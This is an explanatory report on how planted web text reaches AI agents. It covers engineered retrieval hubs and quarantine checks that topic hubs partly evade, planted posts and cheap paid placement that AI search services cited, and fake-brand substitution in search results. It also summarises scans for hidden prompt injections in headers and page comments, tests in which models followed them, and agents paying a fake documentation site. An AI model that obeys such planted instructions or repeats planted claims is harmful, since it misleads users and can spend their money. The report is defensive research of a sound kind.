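The scanner caught 90% of the engineered hubs when Habler and colleagues let it flag 0.2% of all items, and all of them when they let it flag 0.4%. On a million passages from real web documents, the engineered hubs scored 5.8 times as high as the 99th percentile of clean passages.

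These rates suit a company's document store better than the web. Flagging 0.2% of a million items leaves 2,000 to check. Microsoft describes covering trillions of web pages, and 0.2% of a single trillion is two billion. A web search engine would have to act automatically, for example by lowering the rank of suspicious items, which Habler and colleagues also suggest. Agents can also retrieve a hub before the next scan finds it, and the scanner's sample queries have to resemble what users ask.

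### Checking items before they enter

Pathak and Sharma moved the test to the moment of entry. Their system keeps a set of sample queries and, for each one, the similarity score of the item currently in tenth place. A new document d would enter the top ten for query q_j if its similarity exceeded that score, τ_j. The system calculates the share of the M sample queries for which this would happen:

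h(d) = (number of queries with d·q_j > τ_j) / M

If a document ranks in the top ten for too large a share of sample queries, it goes into quarantine for review and no agent can retrieve it. In the main test, the limit was about 0.07% of 5,571 sample queries, or roughly four. That is about eight times the average, since an average document in the collection would be in the top ten for only about half a query.

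The check caught every broad hub that was an ideal vector with no real text behind it. When the hubs were real text, it caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run. Adding a document to the index took about 3.1% longer with the check. It wrongly flagged only 1.1% to 1.2% of ordinary documents from the collection, but it also flagged 86% of natural hubs. Counting how often a document appears in search results cannot distinguish natural hubs from engineered ones, so someone has to use other evidence, such as how trustworthy the source is.

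An attacker might try to escape by making a hub that appears for one topic and stays quiet elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues had found that methods for reducing natural hubness failed against such hubs. Pathak and Sharma tested ideal arrows that traded reach for secrecy:

| Top-ten appearances on the target topic | Top-ten appearances for all sample queries | Caught by the check |
|---|---|---|
| 93% of queries | 21% | 100% |
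| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | under 0.1% | 35.5% |

The quietest hubs mostly evaded the check, but they appeared for few queries even on their own topic. Pathak and Sharma's explanation is that the average queries for different topics point in similar directions, so moving an item closer to one topic also moves it closer to the rest. The result depended on the embedding model, and with one of the five they tried, the check caught only 58% of topic hubs.

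The two teams disagree about whether scanning each topic separately helps. Habler and colleagues found that it caught all the targeted hubs that a general scan had missed. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit, but on their collection Habler and colleagues' general scan already caught everything. They also found an exception in an isolated set of COVID-19 documents, for which they had only 50 queries, where an effective hub could escape both kinds of check. Specialised subjects with few sample queries may therefore be the hardest to protect.

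Neither defence would stop every planted document. A page that gives a false answer to one common question is not a hub by this measure, and an attacker could also use many documents that each stay below the limit.

### Private document stores and the open web

Adding a document to a private store's index takes different work from getting a page into a web index. In a company's store, anyone who can share a file or submit a support ticket may be able to add a document. Habler and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs in which a single document made Microsoft 365 Copilot confidently give false answers. In another, by Noma Security, hidden instructions in one shared Google document led Gemini's search to leak private emails and files. Neither attack needed a document that ranked high for thousands of unrelated queries, but each could reach only agents that searched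 the affected store.

A web index could expose far more agents to a page, but the page has to pass more stages first. A crawler has to find it, and the search company then removes duplicates, filters spam and reranks the remaining candidates. Crawling may be the easiest stage to pass. Rudzki describes an experiment by a colleague, Metehan Yesilyurt, who published a test website with a billion pages. OpenAI's crawler had fetched six million of them by early September 2026, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT would use those pages in an answer.

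None of the three hubness studies placed an engineered item in a live web search engine, so the chance that such an item would survive the later stages is unknown. Zhang and colleagues assumed knowledge of the embedding model in their main test, and that knowledge is not always hard to get. Microsoft has published Harrier, the family of embedding models on which Web IQ builds, although the versions in use may differ from the public ones. Microsoft's spam filters and final ranking remain private.

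## Can outsiders place text on the sites that agents read most?

A site that agents read often can spread contamination only if someone can put bad text on it. How much of the site's audience an outsider can reach depends on how they add the text.

Outsiders can place text most easily on forums, blog hosts and video sites, where anyone with an account can publish a new page. However, the new page starts with no links or readers of its own.

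Outsiders can reach more agents sooner by adding text to an existing shared page than by publishing a new one. A Wikipedia article or an old forum thread may already rank high for many questions, and added text benefits from that rank. But other contributors can remove the addition, and busy pages often have many people watching them.

Marketplaces, retailers and directories publish listings that third parties write. Usually only sellers can add listings, and the site decides which fields they fill in, so there is less room for free text.

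An outsider can also take over a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it. They then control the whole site and can serve any text at the old addresses, which other sites still link to. However, the owners of the most-read sites rarely let a domain lapse, so the risk is greater for smaller sites that were once popular. Figures for how often agents read such domains are hard to find.

For shopping questions, the top search result is often on a site where any account holder can publish. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected the first ten usable search results for questions about 225 products and services in China. Such sites supplied at least 52% of the first-ranked pages, but only about 19% of those ranked fourth to tenth. Shops, marketplaces and sites that Luo and Chen couldn't classify together supplied 56% of all the pages.

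### How high are the barriers?

Who can publish on a page depends on the site that hosts it, not on the AI search service that cites it. Liu and colleagues audited several of these services and found that between six and ten of each service's ten most-cited domains accepted posts from ordinary users, with an average of 8.2. Among the top 20, the average was 12.7. The ten most-cited domains were therefore more likely to be open than the next ten, of which only about 4.5 were open on average.

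These counts are for domains, not pages. If a site carries both public posts and professional articles, a service may cite mostly the articles.

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to register three accounts on each of 22 sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. On 15 sites, the barriers to opening an account and to posting were both low or medium. On 18 sites, posts appeared within minutes or without any visible review.

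The other sites required proof of identity, a minimum number of followers or a publishing partnership, or blocked new accounts. Reddit, the most cited site in the audit, was among the harder ones to post on. Opening an account took only an email address, but new users needed a record of well-received contributions before they could post freely, and moderators often deleted posts. The number of open sites is therefore a poor guide to how long a post will survive on any one of them.

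### The planted-post experiment

Liu and colleagues then tested whether AI services would cite new posts on these sites. For each service, they chose the site it cited most among those where they could publish. This gave nine sites, and they published three articles on each, 27 in total. One article was about an invented engineering concept, one about an invented keyboard, and one about whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Each article contained recognisable markers.

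For seven days, Liu and colleagues put the same questions to all ten services and collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker. The 1,004 answers include some from before a service had found the articles and some from services that never cited them, so they also calculated rates starting from the day a service first cited an article on the topic.

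| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing one, after first citation | Answers repeating a marker, after first citation | Answers citing one, whole week (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% |

The estimates in the last column assume that each topic accounted for a third of the answers. The gap between topics is wider in these estimates than in the rates after first citation, which leave out the seven services that never cited the articles on the product or the opinion topic. Over the whole week, answers about the concept were about four times as likely to cite a planted article as answers about the product, and about eight times as likely as answers about the opinion topic.

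Competition from other pages is a plausible reason. Nobody else had written about the invented concept, so a service that searched for it had little else to cite. The keyboard was invented too, but a question about which keyboard to buy also brings up pages about real ones. The articles on junior programmers competed with years of debate. Liu and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to competition, because the topics also differed in subject and in the kind of question asked. Still, the results suggest that planted text can have little effect on a well-covered topic, even on a popular site.

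Many answers cited an article without using its distinctive claims. After Alibaba's Qwen first cited the keyboard articles, it cited them in 57% of its answers but repeated one of their distinctive claims in only 3%. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37% of its answers but never repeated any of their distinctive claims.

A second trial covered ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a theme park, with one post about each on three sites. Of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. Nine of the ten topics got at least one citation, and the exception was a storage box whose name the services apparently misread. The trial shows that the first result can be repeated, but it doesn't test whether the same method works for topics that already have coverage, since none of the ten had any.

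### How much does the choice of site matter?

Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that AI services cite often and the other on a site that the services cite rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first.

The researchers then kept adding articles to the little-cited sites to see how many it would take to get the same result. The most successful of these sites needed 20. On a WordPress site they hosted themselves, 40 articles produced no citation within a week.

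This is direct evidence that concentration helps an outsider, because one post on a hub achieved what took at least 20 posts elsewhere. That ratio isn't a general rule, however, because the topics and sites differed from pair to pair, and crawlers may need more than a week to find a new website.

Publishing more articles on the same popular site increased citations, but less than proportionally. One article on a Chinese news and blogging site got 24 citations across the ten services, and 20 articles there got 128. The two tests used different invented topics, so the change of topic may explain some of the increase.

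### What happened after deletion?

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after the measurements on day 11 and kept asking the same questions for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept on day 15, though citations of the opinion articles had stopped by day 12. Qwen had cited the keyboard articles before the deletion, but afterwards Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao cited them instead.

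Stored copies in search indexes are the likely explanation, but four days is too short to show how long the old text would have lasted.

### What does $14 buy?

Some companies sell this kind of placement as generative engine optimization (GEO), which aims to make a client more visible in AI answers. Much of it is ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, whose advertised starting prices ranged from $280 a year to $2,500 a month.

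The researchers paid one Chinese vendor $14 for its cheapest option to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, four of which match sources that AI services often cite. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase.

The vendor used accounts that had already posted about unrelated products, so restrictions on new accounts would not have stopped it. One purchase isn't enough to tell how often such services succeed, and this one again promoted something that no other page described.

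Vendors can apparently also use online text to get AI assistants to recommend products. Luo and Chen report that in March 2026 China Central Television exposed operators who posted fake reviews online and, within hours, got a made-up brand into the top recommendations of leading Chinese AI assistants.

### Can one page sell a fake product?

Most shopping questions bring up many pages about real products, so they are a good test of whether competing pages protect an answer from false ones. Luo and Chen saved real search results for 225 products and, on selected pages, replaced the most prominent real brand with a made-up one. They edited only the saved copies, so no false page went onto the live web. They then asked 12 language models for recommendations and counted a model as fooled if its answer named the fake brand.

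When a single altered page was ranked first, it fooled the two most vulnerable of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) up to 27% of the time on questions about digital products. The least vulnerable model named the fake brand about 2% of the time under the same conditions. When Luo and Chen moved the page to any place from second to tenth, it fooled the models only 1% to 4% of the time.

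Altering the top three pages had a much larger effect. The 12 models then named the fake brand on 13.3% to 73.8% of questions, with an average of 42.7%. Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the fake brand about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

With three altered pages, the models recommended the fake brand for 23% of questions about phones and computers and 82% of questions about restaurants. Luo and Chen also asked six of the models for recommendations without any search results and measured how much their lists of brands agreed. The fake brands tended to do worse in categories where the models agreed more (a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories).

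Competing pages can keep a planted page from ranking high, and what a model has already learned can make it less likely to accept the page's claims. A topic can have the first protection without the second. The web has plenty of restaurant reviews, for example, but a model may have learned little about the restaurants in one city, so its answer depends heavily on the search results.

The 27% is consistent with the field experiment, because Luo and Chen started from pages that already ranked high, while Liu and colleagues' posts first had to get into the search results. Suppose a planted page ranked first for one question in ten and was missing from the results for the rest. Even if the model recommended the fake product 27% of the time when the page appeared, it would do so in only about 3% of all answers.

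Replacing a brand is also an unusually strong change, because it gives the fake product the praise that reviewers wrote for a real one and removes the real one from the page. When Luo and Chen instead inserted a paragraph about the fake brand and left the rest of the page alone, this worked less well on average. Someone who can only add a comment is closer to this weaker case.

### Adding text to a page that already ranks

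An outsider who adds text to an established page avoids much of the competition for a place in the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents that run many searches and write a long report. They found that the agents repeatedly retrieved the same user-written pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions comparing products.

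For each agent and topic, Zhang and colleagues picked the user-written page that appeared most often and simulated adding a short passage to it that promoted a fictional product or service. They inserted the passage into the search results before the agent received them, so the real page stayed unchanged. The agents received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the fictional product or service.

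Exposure was highest for subjects discussed widely online, such as dating apps and cancelling a broadband contract. It was almost zero for two topics about food supplements, where few user-written pages came up repeatedly. Liu and colleagues' experiment found the opposite pattern. Heavy coverage of a subject protects better against new pages than against changes to existing ones, because a new post has to outrank many existing pages, while text added to one of those pages benefits from the ranking it already has.

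The simulation probably overstates the effect of a real comment. In the main test, the added text went straight into the short extract that a search engine shows for each result, but a real comment in a long thread might never appear there. When Zhang and colleagues put a longer text at the end of complete Reddit threads, using three pages per topic, 18% to 31% of reports still named the fictional item. They didn't test whether moderators would remove the text before an agent read it.

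Commercial research agents differ in how much they rely on user-written sites. On the same 176 questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from these sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

### Wikipedia, open but closely watched

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but damaging edits often don't stay up for long. *Examining the popularity of Wikipedia articles* (West.andrew.g and Milowent, 2013), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, analyzed about 500,000 of them. Half lasted less than 100 seconds, and the median damaging edit had one reader.

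Volunteers and software both look for bad edits on Wikipedia. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) describes bots that undo vandalism, filters that check edits, volunteers who patrol recent changes, and watchlists that help editors follow particular articles. Administrators can also protect an article by restricting who may edit it. Murimi (2026) found in *Popularity, Quality, and Protection in Wikipedia's Most-Read Articles* that popularity is a significant indicator that an article needs protection.

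Quick removal doesn't prevent exposure on the busiest pages. About 10% of the damaging edits that West.andrew.g and Milowent studied had at least 100 readers, often because someone had briefly damaged a very popular article. The 100th most-read article at the time got just over 10,000 views a day, so an edit that lasted 100 seconds would have had about 12 readers. On the night of Whitney Houston's death in 2012, her article got 425 views a second at its peak. At that rate, an edit that lasted 100 seconds would have had about 42,500 readers.

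*Spamming for Science*, by West, Hayati and colleagues, describes a university experiment in which researchers placed 341 advertising links on heavily read Wikipedia articles. The links lasted 93 seconds on average but still reached about 14,000 people, or 41 per link. The experiment divided reviewers, partly because the readers had not consented to it. The researchers later told the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, about the weakness they had used.

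Subtle false claims last longer than obvious damage. *48 hours on wikipedia* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2008) describes a test in which a researcher added small false statements to biographies of philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. The median response took two hours and 15 minutes, and about twice as long on less prominent articles. Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results". A false claim on a less prominent article may therefore stay up longer but reach fewer agents, if the article gets less than half the traffic of a prominent one.

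Some errors on Wikipedia last for years. In a small sample examined by The Signpost (2009), editors undid half of the vandalism within about four minutes, but an estimated 10% lasted for months or years. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct citations of papers that were later retracted. Zhang and colleagues mention one editor whose hundreds of false articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia went unnoticed for more than a decade.

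The Signpost's *Vandalism study* (2007) reports a University of Minnesota estimate that 0.37% of Wikipedia page views, or about one in 270, showed a damaged article. The data come from the site's early years, and the researchers credited repair bots with interrupting a rise in the rate in 2006. An AI agent that reads the live page would face similar odds if it opened the same articles as people.

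Protection also varies by language. An analysis posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia staff and volunteers track projects, looked at election-related Wikipedia articles. Among the low-quality edits that editors removed, the median edit lasted three minutes on the English Wikipedia and two hours on the Hindi one. A bot undid 10% of the low-quality edits in English and none in Hindi. Żatuchin found that AI answers often cite Wikipedia in smaller languages too, so slow removal in those editions could affect agents that search in those languages.

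## Where on the web has contamination been found so far?

The largest search of the public web found hidden instructions to AI systems on about eight pages per million, mostly on less popular sites. These instructions are the easiest kind of contamination to search for because many use the same few phrases. False claims look like any other text, so evidence about them comes mainly from what AI search tools and chatbots cite and repeat.

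### The largest scan for hidden instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then removed pages that only discuss the subject, such as tutorials and news articles. Of the 27,860 matches, 12,075 were genuine. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses searched.

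Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so an affected host had 34 affected pages on average. Some sites repeat the same text on almost every page. Five of the ten most common texts appeared on one or two hosts each, but on as many as 3,368 pages in total.

Khodayari and colleagues also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Both scan network addresses instead of following links, so they can find servers that no page links to. These results raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Censys supplied 1,700 of the hosts, but little more than one page per host.

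The number of hosts probably overstates how many people write such instructions. Half of the hosts had the same text, nearly always on a single page, which suggests one product or operator. Agents that find pages through links or searches may never reach these servers. The rate of eight per million excludes them because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan only for matching pages and had no total for comparison.

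Just over half of the instructions were in response headers, which are information that a server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display. Many of the others were in comments in the page's code or in data meant for search engines. Site owners had also hidden text on the page itself, for example by matching its colour to the background. When the researchers opened the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 instructions that a human visitor could see. An agent's software may discard headers and comments before the model reads the page, so many of these instructions would reach only some agents.

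### What are the instructions for?

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose, and some of them have more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 7,311 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| No clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
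| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruptive texts ask for useless output, such as random numbers. The researchers class these texts as offensive, but some site owners put the same request next to a notice forbidding AI training, so many of these texts are better described as protests. Only 157 instructions contain commands meant to do damage, such as deleting files or a database.

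Bot detection is often a reasonable precaution. An employer may add a line to a job advert asking any AI system writing an application to include a certain phrase, which then shows that the applicant used AI. Job applicants also write instructions aimed at AI systems. The scan found 48 texts intended to make hiring software prefer a particular candidate.

About 80% of the instructions came from the site's own operator. 20% were in material the site hosts for others, such as job adverts, and 1.4% were in comments or other user contributions (the groups overlap slightly). Adding text to someone else's popular page worked well in the simulations described earlier but is rare in these data. This may be partly because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Moderators may also delete such comments before a crawler arrives.

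An operator's text can reach only the operator's own audience. For most of these pages, that audience is probably small.

### Are popular sites less affected?

Khodayari and colleagues looked up the affected domains in the Tranco popularity ranking. Contamination rates were lower among the top 10,000 and highest between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. Some very popular sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services were exceptions, with raised rates. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates.

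If popular sites have lower contamination rates, the contaminated share of reads is smaller than the contaminated share of pages. Suppose the top 10,000 sites receive 70% of all reads, as they do in people's browsing, and have a tenth of the rate of other sites. The contaminated share of reads would then be 37% of what it would be if pages were read at random (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1). The benefit would be smaller for AI search tools, which cite many sites outside the top million. Browsing agents also spend much of their time in online shops, which are one of the exceptions.

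### How long do the texts stay up?

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to see how old the instructions were. Among pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already had an instruction. The share was 77% for copies from six months before and 93% for copies from three months before.

These figures overstate how long a typical text survives, because a crawl is more likely to catch texts that stay up longer. A text that lasts two years is about 24 times as likely to be online on the day of a crawl as one that lasts a month. A crawler that visits a Wikipedia page at a random moment in the month has about one chance in 26,000 of catching an edit that lasts 100 seconds. The scan therefore provides almost no evidence about the brief contamination that is common on closely watched pages.

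By January 2026, about three months after the crawl, 34% of the instructions embedded in the main content of pages had disappeared, for instance because a job listing had closed. Instructions in headers may last longer, since they are part of a server's settings and few people look at them.

### How often do models follow them?

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different instructions from the scan. They gave 13 models a page containing each instruction, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

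| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Models followed 3.9% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text, but only 1.1% when they received its HTML code. Plain text omits the code that shows a text is hidden. Some HTML pages were also too long for some models, and 20.3% of the HTML runs gave no usable answer. Excluding those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

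The low rate for closed models is based on five cases and two models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. On plain text alone, every group except the small models followed 2.4% to 3.4% of the instructions. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but still followed it.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of the danger to an agent that opens pages at random. If eight pages per million are affected and the agent follows the instructions 3.9% of the time, it would follow one about once every 3 million page reads. At the 0.6% rate for closed models, that falls to about once every 20 million. A million agents that each read 20 random pages a day would follow around six instructions a day at the higher rate, and most of these would be requests for something like random numbers.

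The estimate could be too high or too low. Agents choose pages that rank well for a question rather than at random. These pages are often on popular sites, which have lower contamination rates, but an attacker can also build a page to rank for one particular question. The count of affected pages is a lower bound because the phrase list misses disguised instructions and most non-English ones.

The 3.9% rate is uncertain too. It gives each of the 100 tested texts equal weight, whereas on the web 54 basic wordings account for 95% of all instructions. Some of the tested texts may have been lost when the page was converted to plain text, which would make the models look safer than they are. A summary is also a short task with no actions, so the rate may differ for an agent that fills in forms or spends money.

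Text written specifically to defeat a model succeeds much more often than the instructions now found on the web. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of its browser agent Claude for Chrome, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protective measures and 11.2% with them, according to *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026). The instructions now on the web are therefore a poor guide to what a capable attacker could achieve.

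### Other scans

Andrews, who works for the security company Signals Corps, searched the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. He found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers were harmless, and most gave the address of the site's llms.txt file, a short guide to the site written for language models. Only 30 sites tried to give an agent orders, and 22 of those did so as a prank.

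Khodayari and colleagues had found instructions in headers on 1,640 hosts, more than 50 times as many as Andrews. Their use of Censys probably explains most of the gap, since Andrews used only pages that a normal crawler had reached. If so, agents rarely visit most of the servers that send such headers.

Andrews also tested whether three Claude models would follow instructions in headers. The models detected the test headers and by default did not act on them. But they followed the instructions in seven of nine runs when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, so a user can unintentionally make an agent vulnerable with an innocent phrase.

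Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 files. According to Search Engine Journal, Common Crawl found four genuine injections, all of which people had inserted to make a point. That is about seven per million files, close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for pages. The reach of these injections is probably tiny. Common Crawl mentions a study by the marketing company Ahrefs in which 97% of llms.txt files had never received a request.

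All these scans can miss text that a server shows only to certain visitors. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them did. A server that can tell agents from people can also show them different text. If it shows a malicious instruction only to one company's agent, Common Crawl's crawler will never receive it.

### Are malicious instructions becoming more common?

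Google's threat researchers scanned several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. They searched for typical phrases, used the Gemini model to judge whether each text was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

At that pace, malicious cases would triple in a year. But Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Two snapshots three months apart are also weak evidence of a trend, because each crawl covers a different selection of pages.

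Most of what Google found was again pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One site tried to waste AI systems' resources by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google saw few attempts to steal data and described them as unsophisticated. It left social media for a separate study, and both its scan and the one by Khodayari and colleagues miss many of the sites where outsiders can post most easily.

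Security companies that search for attacks have found more serious cases than the broad scans have. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two found by Forcepoint. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, and another was designed to send payments to a donation link. Forcepoint also saw the same wording on several domains, which it took as a sign of shared tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

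In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*. The team documented 22 techniques in use on live pages, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. It also reported what it considers the first known case of someone using hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Reports like these show that attacks exist but not how common they are, because the companies searched where they expected to find attacks.

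*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises findings from the security company Zscaler, which include the cases most relevant to how many agents a contaminated page can reach. In two campaigns, attackers manipulated search rankings to push their own sites up the results. One site imitated a software library's documentation and told programming agents to pay $3 for a key that would fix an error. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 different models in turn, and four of them made the payment.

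The estimate of one followed instruction in 3 million reads doesn't measure the risk from a page like this, because almost no agent would open it at random, but many of the agents looking for help with that error might. The attackers needed only a high place in the results for one question, not a popular site. The share of agents that would pay also depends on how many run on the four vulnerable models, so it can't be estimated as four out of 26.

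The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged it genuine when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler also gave the models the real DeBank site, none of them made that mistake.

### Machine-written sources in AI answers

Few studies have tried to count false claims across the web. Some researchers have instead looked for text written by AI, which a program can detect without checking whether it is true. *Synthetic Sources?* put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Pangram, a detection program, examined the text of 19,154 sources that the services had cited and classed 16% as AI-generated.

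The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These percentages don't all use the same base, but Copilot's lead is too large for this difference to explain. Health had the highest share of any topic, at 16.3%, although the study's introduction lists the environment as the highest.

The true share of AI-generated text among the sources these services cite is probably higher than 16%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. Only part of the AI-generated text is likely to be contamination, because such text isn't necessarily false. The study didn't check the sources for accuracy, and some of them were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers.

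Like the hidden instructions, the AI-generated sources were mostly outside the hubs. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. Two-thirds of the domains with any AI-generated source had just one. The services also shared few of these sources. The four services' separate counts add up to 3,633, but there were only 3,056 different sources, so at least four-fifths of them appeared in only one service's answers.

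A wide spread like this limits how many agents any one bad page can reach. It doesn't reduce how much machine-written text agents read in total, and it makes that text harder to check because a service would have to assess thousands of little-known sites.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected mass contamination is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The articles seemed to have very few readers, and one of the English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The American Sunlight Project suggested that the articles might be meant for AI systems instead,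 and called the practice "LLM grooming".

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim it used a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the common view that this proves flooding the web with articles works. In their smaller audit of four chatbots, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. They argued that chatbots cite such sites mainly when reliable sources have published little or nothing on the question, a gap researchers call a data void.

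The difference between 33% and 5% is partly due to the questions. Two of NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt assumed that the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it. These prompts are a fair test of what a chatbot can be led to say, but they overstate how often ordinary users would see the claims.

If the network's claims appear in AI answers because of sheer volume, they should also turn up on subjects that major news outlets cover heavily. If they appear because there is little other coverage, they should turn up mostly on obscure questions, and a few articles should be enough to put them there.

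Evidence from other cases favours missing coverage as the explanation. In the planted-post experiment, AI services cited articles about an invented concept far more often than articles on a much-debated topic. Zscaler's fake DeBank site likewise fooled models only when they didn't have the real one. But neither test involved political news, and neither could detect whether the volume of articles affects models trained on them.

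Volume and missing coverage can also work together. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day, in many languages, will sometimes be the first or only source on a narrow question, such as a rumour about a local official, without having to predict what people will ask. A direct test would compare false claims that the network repeated equally often but other outlets covered to different degrees. If chatbots stopped repeating a claim soon after a reliable outlet published a correction, missing coverage would be the better explanation.

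## What happens when many models are trained on the same web corpus?

A web corpus is a large collection of crawled text used to train models. It is a different kind of hub from a popular page because agents never open it. Open corpora typically come from Common Crawl, the archive that researchers also scanned for hidden instructions. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

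Developers rarely train on the raw Common Crawl archive, which is full of duplicates and junk. Research groups filter it into smaller corpora and publish them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that two leading corpora, FineWeb and DCLM, come entirely from Common Crawl, as do 97% of the documents in a third, Dolma 3. One crawl can therefore supply many corpora, each of which can be used to train many models, and each model can be used in many agents.

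Suppose a bad page enters the crawl and two of ten corpora keep it. If 20% of all agents run on models trained on those two, the page has reached all of those agents, even if nobody ever visited it. In the earlier Zipf example, with each agent reading 20 pages, a page would have to be about the sixth most-read to reach that many agents through live reading. But a single page among billions will rarely change how a model behaves. The danger depends on how much planted text is needed to change a model's behavior and how much of that text gets into the corpora.

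### How does Common Crawl choose its pages?

Common Crawl can't fetch the whole web, so each monthly crawl is a sample. Link popularity influences the sample mainly through the domain. Nagel (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, explained on Common Crawl's mailing list that a domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. The rank comes from a measure called harmonic centrality:

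H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u)

The sum covers every other domain u, and d(v,u) is the number of links on the shortest path between v and u. If 100 domains are one link away from v and 10,000 are two links away, they add 100 + 5,000 = 5,100 to its score. According to Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics*, PageRank is easier to manipulate than this score because spammers can raise it by building many pages that link to each other.

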